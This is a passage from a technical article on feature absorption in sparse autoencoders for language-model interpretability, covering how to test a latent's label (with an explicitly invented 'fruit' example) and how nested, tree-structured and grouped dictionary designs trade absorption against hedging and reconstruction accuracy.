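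Good results for single latents also need a suitable baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random initial values. The best single latents from these partly random SAEs classified concepts about as accurately as the best from fully trained SAEs. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

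### How much of the gap absorption could explain

None of these comparisons tested for absorption directly, but some of their results fit it better than others.

Absorption could help explain why a single latent does poorly while a group does well. If specific latents have absorbed parts of a general one, adding them to the detector recovers the missed cases. Accuracy rose on almost all 113 datasets as Kantamneni and colleagues added latents. But it would also rise without absorption if the concept were a combination of several features. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may well be such a concept, in which case we shouldn't expect any single latent to match it.

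Absorption by a few latents can't easily explain why probes still outperform groups of 128 latents, since those groups could include the absorbing latents. But if hundreds of latents had each absorbed a few rare cases, the selection could leave most of them out, because it favours latents whose average activation differs between positive and negative examples.

The effects of L0 and width are mixed evidence for absorption. Classifiers worked better on SAEs with a higher L0, as expected if absorption was a factor, but this could also be because higher-L0 SAEs preserve more of the activations. Width made almost no difference, even though wider SAEs had more absorption in the first-letter experiments.

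Smith and colleagues measured a loss that absorption can't cause. They trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which uses all the latents at once. On new kinds of prompts, the AUC was 0.048 lower than for a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with SAEs trained further on chat data. Absorption leaves the parent's direction in the reconstruction, where a probe could still find it, so this part of the gap must come from information that the SAE discarded.

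A dictionary may also lack a latent for the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment with four SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

The "living room" latent could be a case of absorption, if a latent for French household words supplied the "living room" direction in its place. A simpler explanation is that the latent tracks the English phrase and its label is too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues did not examine which latents fired on the French text, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Another latent was clearly mislabeled. It detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

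The comparison may also be the wrong test of an SAE. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued in reply to Smith and colleagues that even an SAE with a perfect latent for every concept might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. On this view, the results show that probes are better detectors but are weak evidence of whether the latents match the model's features. The objection doesn't apply to cases like "living room", where the researchers looked at which instances a particular latent missed.

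### How to check one label

The methods above can be combined into a check that anyone with access to the model and the SAE could run on a single label:

1. Collect instances of the concept without looking at the latent, along with similar texts that are not instances. Write them by hand, generate them, or filter them from real text.
2. Run them through the model and the SAE, and list the instances on which the latent is silent. Sort the list by type of instance.
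3. Use a probe to check that the model represents the concept on those instances, and reread them for mistakes.
4. For the remaining instances, calculate how much each active latent contributes along the probe's direction, as in SAEBench's absorption score. If the model can answer a question about the concept, confirm the result by ablation.
5. Add the exceptions to the label, or give one label to the whole group of latents. Then measure precision and recall again on new texts.

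The texts should put each instance in varied contexts, because even a small change in wording can affect which latents fire. Bolik and colleagues found that how much the set of active latents changes does not correspond to how much people think the meaning has changed.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) includes a small test similar to the first two steps. One SAE had five latents with labels related to coffee. The researchers chose ten words to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for a latent about cafes and coffee culture, and checked which latents fired on which words. One of the five fired on coffee terms much more generally than the others, and a reader could not tell this from the labels alone.

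**An invented example.** Suppose a latent has the label "fruit". A tester lists 50 fruits and generates 20 sentences about each, for 1,000 instances. The tester also collects 1,000 sentences about vegetables, other foods, Apple computers and orange paint. The latent fires on 860 of the fruit sentences and 10 of the others, so its precision is 99% and its recall is 86%. It is silent on 140 instances:

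| Subject of the sentences | Silent instances | Does the probe find "fruit"? | "Fruit" direction in the reconstruction (typical fruit: 9.5) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, olives, cucumbers | 60 | Rarely | Near 0 | The list is too broad |
| Kiwi birds, BlackBerry phones | 8 | No | Near 0 | The texts are wrong |
| Apples, bananas, oranges | 58 | Yes | About 9 | Absorption |
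| Various other fruits | 14 | Yes | About 1 | The SAE lost the signal |

To avoid deciding the answer in advance, the tester trains the probe on separate sentences that leave out tomatoes, olives and cucumbers. Botanists classify these as fruits, but the model apparently doesn't represent them as fruit in sentences about cooking. Excluding these foods and the eight mistaken texts leaves 932 instances. The latent detects 860 of them, for a corrected recall of 92%.

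The next step is to find which latents supply the "fruit" direction on the other silent instances:

| Word | Contribution of the "fruit" latent | Largest contribution from another latent | All remaining latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Apple | 0 | 8.1 ("apple") | 1.2 |
| Banana | 0 | 7.6 ("banana") | 1.6 |
| Orange | 0 | 6.9 ("orange") | 2.0 |

The "apple" latent might have a value of 54 and a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the probe, which gives 54 × 0.15 = 8.1. Starting from the words on which the main latent doesn't fire is important because comparing similar latents, as Kim and colleagues did, could miss an absorbing latent that hardly resembles the main one.

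To confirm that the model uses the "fruit" part of the "apple" latent, the tester can repeat the two ablations from the "short" example with the prompt "An apple is a kind of".

The tester could now correct the label to "fruit as food, except apples, bananas and most oranges", or treat the four latents as a group that detects fruit whenever any of them fires. The group detects 918 of the 932 instances, a recall of 98.5%. But the "apple" and "orange" latents also fire on some sentences about computers and paint. If that raises the number of false alarms from 10 to 55, precision falls from 99% to 94%.

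The recall of 92% also depends on giving each fruit the same number of sentences. Suppose apples, bananas and oranges make up 40% of all mentions of fruit in real text. The latent detects only 2 of the 60 sentences about them, or 3%, and 98% of the sentences about other fruits:

0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.60

On real text, then, the latent would miss about 40% of mentions, even though it regularly misses only three of the remaining 47 fruits.

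### What the tests cost, and where they can go wrong

The check needs labelled data, and anyone with enough of it can also train a probe, which will usually detect the concept better. If the aim is only to detect fruit, there may be little reason to repair the latent. The check is more useful to someone who wants to know what the latent represents, or who found a concept through the SAE that they hadn't thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones.

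Labelled data can also be wrong, which lowers a latent's score even when the latent is right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammar judgements. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar problem with photographs of birds, where a latent matched to striped breasts fired on a bird that had one but that annotators had mislabelled.

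When a judge filters real text for a rare concept, its false positives can also outnumber the real cases. Suppose 160 of 160,000 snippets contain the concept, and the judge finds them all but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It then accepts about 1,600 snippets that don't contain the concept, so a latent that fires on exactly the right 160 would appear to have a recall of 9% (160 out of about 1,760). Anthropic reduced this risk by focusing on ratings of 9 and 10, but a high cutoff also removes passing mentions, which a latent may be more likely to miss.

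Generated texts avoid the problem of rarity but may differ from real ones. In the sensitivity study, about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and latents failed more often when this lead-in was short. Eight latents had a sensitivity of zero despite a label score above 0.9, and Tian and colleagues think short lead-ins may explain three of these zeros. The generated texts for a latent also resembled one another more than real examples did. Among generated texts, 28% of pairs shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the activating word, compared with 18% among real examples.

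Finally, a small sample may contain none of the cases a latent misses. If a latent fires on all 20 sentences about pears, it could still miss up to 14% of such sentences, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 sentences for each fruit, or 15,000 for the whole list.

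## Dictionary designs that reduce absorption, and their costs

Developers can change the number of latents and L0, but this alone does not remove absorption. In the first-letter experiments, some absorption remained at an L0 of 445. A higher L0 also made first-letter latents less precise, and a narrower dictionary increases hedging. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at L0 values from 20 to 1,000 and found that no single value was best on every test. Several groups have therefore changed the training objective.

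### Nested dictionaries

The best-studied of these designs is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and define five nested dictionaries: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

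The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK picks the active latents from the whole dictionary, as in an ordinary SAE. The decoder then produces five reconstructions, each from the active latents in one of the nested dictionaries. The loss is the sum of their errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 contributes only to the fifth. Training therefore tends to put widely useful concepts first and specific ones later.

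The SAEs from the proof of absorption show why this protects the parent's latent. Suppose the main latent is in an inner dictionary and the child's latent is outside it. When both features are present, the main latent has the value 1 − d, where d is the degree of absorption. The inner dictionary has to reconstruct P + C from that latent alone:

inner reconstruction = (1 − d)P

inner error = ‖dP + C‖² = 1 + d²

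The inner dictionary has no room for the child latent, so it cannot reconstruct C at any d. Absorption also adds error in reconstructing P. If 5% of inputs contain both features, full absorption doubles the average inner error from 0.05 to 0.10. The full dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly at any d.

With a sparsity penalty of weight λ on both dictionaries, the part of the nested loss that depends on the degree of absorption, d, is p₁₁(d² − 2λd), which is lowest at d = λ (for λ up to 1). The nested loss would therefore leave almost no absorption at the weight of 0.00003 used in the toy experiments. An ordinary SAE has its lowest loss at d = 1, however small the penalty.

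This protection works only if a boundary between levels separates the parent's latent from the child's. If both lie among the first 2,048 latents, or both among the last 34,816, every reconstruction that can use one can use the other, and training still favors absorption. Consistent with this, Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three levels than with five, and slightly less with ten. But the ten-level version did much worse at preserving the language model's predictions and had lower label scores.

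They also tested the design on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In the ordinary SAE, a parent feature's latent stopped activating when one of its children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, it stayed active whichever child was present, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features. The conditions were favourable, since the Matryoshka SAE had exactly one latent per feature and its sparsity penalty was adjusted during training to match the true average number of active features, which a developer working on a language model wouldn't know.

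### What the benchmarks found

For their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. They compared them with six other designs of the same size, using SAEBench's tests. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with BatchTopK, the closest ordinary design, was:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
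| Main latents per letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The test adds up the contributions of all the main latents, so BatchTopK had three per letter to cover the words. It still scored far worse, which makes the gap in absorption more impressive.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than ordinary SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss because absorption is one way an ordinary SAE saves latents for other uses. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. Training with five levels took about 50% longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, label scores were comparable to those of BatchTopK and higher than those of many other designs.

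Training a second SAE on the decoder directions, as was done to split the "Einstein" latent, gives further evidence. For dictionaries of about 37,000 latents, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions but only 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's, so the Matryoshka latents share fewer components. Less absorption would have this effect, but so would having fewer latents for combinations such as "red triangle".

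Karvonen and colleagues reached similar conclusions across the seven designs in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and plain ReLU SAEs the worst. Matryoshka SAEs also led on five of the eight tests at L0 values from 40 to 200, but often had no advantage above 200. Among the other designs, reconstruction accuracy did not reliably predict absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs trained with a gradually changing penalty (p-annealing), but had more absorption.

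SAEBench is not an independent check on Matryoshka SAEs, since Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers. The design does have some independent support. Two groups first developed it separately and under the same name, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) presents this as a natural replication. Later work on GPT-2 small by the developers of Tree SAEs also found less first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs.

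These absorption scores all come from spelling tasks. On the concept families described earlier, the Matryoshka SAE's mean absorption was still close to half, only about nine points below BatchTopK's, so nesting can leave a lot of measured absorption in place. That comparison used a different language model and different SAEs, so it doesn't show that the benefit shrinks for concepts other than spelling.

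### The price of narrow inner levels

In the calculation above, the inner dictionary always loses the child's direction. It can reduce that error by tilting the main latent towards the child, a fault called hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner level behaves like a narrow SAE. The innermost level has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where they measured the most hedging in ordinary SAEs.

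The inner latents don't behave exactly like a separate narrow SAE, because the outer reconstructions also influence them. Once the child has its own latent, a parent direction that contains part of the child causes errors whenever the parent occurs alone. Bussmann and colleagues tried removing this influence by training each group of latents without regard to the larger dictionaries. This reduced absorption at low L0 values but made single latents worse at detecting concepts. More hedging would explain both results.

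Chanin and colleagues propose to give each level its own weight in the loss:

L = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + βₙ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The loss is the standard Matryoshka loss if every weight is 1, and an ordinary SAE's loss if every weight except the last is 0. With intermediate weights, hedging and absorption can partly cancel, because hedging adds the child's direction to the main latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it.

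They demonstrated this with a parent feature present on 25% of inputs and three child features, each present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner level held a single latent. The SAE showed absorption when that level had no weight, and hedging when the inner level ignored the outer one. A weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary.

For Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, five levels and an L0 of 40. They kept the outermost weight at 1 and multiplied by a constant for each step inwards. A constant of 0.75 gives these weights:

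| Latents in the level | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Over ten training runs per setting, constants around 0.75 did better than either extreme on feature splitting, on detecting concepts with a few latents, and on removing one concept without disturbing others, and absorption scores remained good. But higher constants did better on a closely related removal test, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why the two tests gave different results. Their main comparison did not measure hedging in the reweighted SAEs, so the evidence that reweighting reduces hedging in language models is indirect.

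Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the inner levels less weight but decided against it. The change improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but increased absorption. This is compatible with the result for 0.75, because their rule made each weight proportional to the number of latents a level adds. With their usual five levels, that would roughly halve the weight at each step inwards, which is a much steeper reduction.

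No single set of weights can balance every family of features, because the right balance depends on how often each child occurs. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work. They expect both faults to remain in the meantime.

### Tree SAEs

A nested dictionary encourages broad and narrow latents but doesn't record which belong together. In *Tree SAE*, Cao and colleagues describe a design that can assign each narrow latent a parent. The usual test for such pairs is activation coverage, the share of tokens activating the child latent on which the parent also fires. They show that high coverage is not enough to establish a hierarchy. One latent in their SAEs had no evident meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded mainly to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning",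 but had perfect coverage of a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired weakly on those words.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition. A linear probe finds the direction v that best separates the child's tokens from all others, and both latents' decoder directions must point towards it:

score = the smaller of cos(v, child's decoder) and cos(v, parent's decoder)

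The time latent passes this test with its more specific time-related children but fails it with the political latent. A fully absorbed pair fails the coverage condition because the parent latent doesn't fire on the child's tokens. An unrelated pair can have perfect coverage but fails the other condition, because its decoder directions don't both contribute to the child's concept.

The probe is an imperfect reference for this purpose. In the simple hierarchy from the proof of absorption, the probe would have to separate P + C from both P and zero. The separator with the widest margin points along C, at a right angle to P, so a correct parent would score zero. Real features are less tidy, and in ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage tended to meet the reconstruction condition more often, but a low score still doesn't prove that two latents are unrelated.

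Training enforces the first condition with a gate. If the parent's latent is silent, the SAE sets the child's latent to zero. For the second condition, the loss adds up reconstruction errors level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues justify this with a simplified case, in which a parent and child latent together reconstruct one concept. If the two decoder directions are at right angles and the latents take their best values, the losses depend only on each direction's cosine with the concept:

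| Parent's cosine | Child's cosine | Ordinary loss | Loss over both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss allows a parent latent to contribute nothing to the child's concept. The loss over both levels penalises this, but it is lowest when the parent latent represents the child's concept by itself. Training therefore tends to move the parent toward the child's concept, though less so when the parent has several children, because it can't match them all at once. The same tendency causes hedging, so the design is unlikely to avoid it.

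The gate makes full absorption impossible between a latent and its assigned parent, because the child's latent can fire only when the parent's does. It does not prevent absorption by latents assigned elsewhere in the tree. Any parent activation above zero also satisfies the gate, so the parent's latent can still fire very weakly while the child's latent supplies most of the shared direction. If the child's latent is useful on tokens outside the parent's concept, training also favors making the parent's latent fire weakly on those tokens. That would improve coverage but make the parent's label less precise.

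Cao and colleagues tested the design on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, 500 million training tokens and L0 values from 32 to 80. On first-letter absorption, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which are also designed for hierarchical features and choose latents one at a time, did worse than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, and their label scores were similar to those of Matryoshka SAEs. With 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but with 49,000 the two had about the same amount.

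The main drawback is unused capacity, because a child assigned to a parent that rarely fires gets little training and may never become active. The software therefore moves inactive children to parents that fire often or leave large errors, and halfway through training it detaches any that are still inactive from the tree. In one four-level SAE, reassignment reduced the share of inactive latents in the third level from 8% to almost none. Cao and colleagues still report more inactive latents than in other designs, and some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

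### Groups of latents for one concept

Both designs above give each latent a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this is one cause of fragmentation when a concept spans several dimensions. They also show that a penalty on the latents' values favours extra directions even when the existing ones can reconstruct the concept exactly.

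Suppose two latents with decoder directions at right angles are both active, and the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values. The penalty makes each value too small by λ, leaving an error of length √2λ along the diagonal between the two directions. Giving a third latent on that diagonal a small value ε lowers the error term by about √2λε and adds only λε to the penalty, so the loss falls. If the first two directions belong to a parent and a child feature, the diagonal is the decoder direction of a fully absorbing latent.

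One design replaces single latents with groups, each of which has several decoder vectors. Only a fixed number of groups can be active on each token, but an active group can use all its vectors, so a diagonal direction inside the group doesn't reduce the number of groups needed. A penalty also shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when only one feature is present, a single group recovers the concept's whole space. The proof doesn't rule out absorption between groups. If "weekday" and "Tuesday" were in separate groups, leaving the weekday group inactive on text about Tuesday would still let another group activate in its place. The design should help most when a parent feature and its children share a group.

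In Mistral-7B, the largest contributions to the representation of months came from 12 latents in an ordinary SAE and from two groups in the new design. One of these groups contained all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. The new design had less absorption than ordinary SAEs on both Mistral-7B and GPT-2. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, Dalili and Mahdavi also found less absorption on concept families, so the evidence extends beyond spelling. The groups identified the members of a family more accurately from a few values, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

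OrtSAE, from 2025, instead discourages overlap between decoder directions, which an absorbing latent creates when it takes on its parent's direction.

### Do the labels become more reliable?

Someone who relies on a label needs to know its latent's recall, but the studies of Matryoshka and Tree SAEs report absorption scores instead. For first letters, the average score is an approximate upper limit on the share of words that the main latents miss, because under SAEBench's formula a word that activates none of them almost always scores 1.

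If Bussmann and colleagues calculated their figures with this formula, their Matryoshka SAE's main latents fired on at least about 95% of the words that the probe classified correctly. For BatchTopK, the minimum is 51%, but actual recall could be much higher because a main latent that fires weakly also raises the score. Recall was therefore high in the Matryoshka SAE, but we can't tell from these figures how much it improved. The BatchTopK minimum also applies to about three latents per letter taken together, so a single latent labelled "starts with S" could miss more.

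Outside spelling, the most direct evidence is an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for both names, as well as a general latent that still fired on them. Bussmann and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens.

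They also tested how well the single best latent classified texts in 35 tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 they tried. But the test selects a latent for a known concept without checking the latent's label. It also averages the latent's values over a whole text, so a latent can do well if it fires often enough on the right kind of text, even if it misses particular words. The differences between designs were also small in SAEBench's version of this test.

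Researchers can compare designs more strictly on a model trained only on chess games, because they can work out the true state of the board. On this model, Matryoshka SAEs matched the board's features about as well as other designs at low L0, and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give these results less weight because the model is small and specialised.

The similar label scores also do not show whether labels for broad latents have improved. The broad latents are the innermost 2,048, which make up only about 3% of a dictionary of 65,536, so SAEBench's sample of 1,000 would typically contain about 30 of them. Yet in a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 of the active latents came from the innermost 2,304. Researchers would need to sample the broad latents separately and measure both precision and recall, since a latent that fires more often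 can gain recall by becoming less precise.

Even a good result might apply to only one trained dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity level. The lower sensitivity of wider Matryoshka SAEs, described earlier, is another reason for caution.

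In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata proposes labelling a language model's neurons directly, which would avoid a learned dictionary. Neurons aren't trained under an SAE's sparsity penalty, so the argument for absorption doesn't carry over directly. Neuron labels can still miss cases. Huang and colleagues counted such misses among the errors in their audit of GPT-2 XL neurons, but didn't report recall separately.
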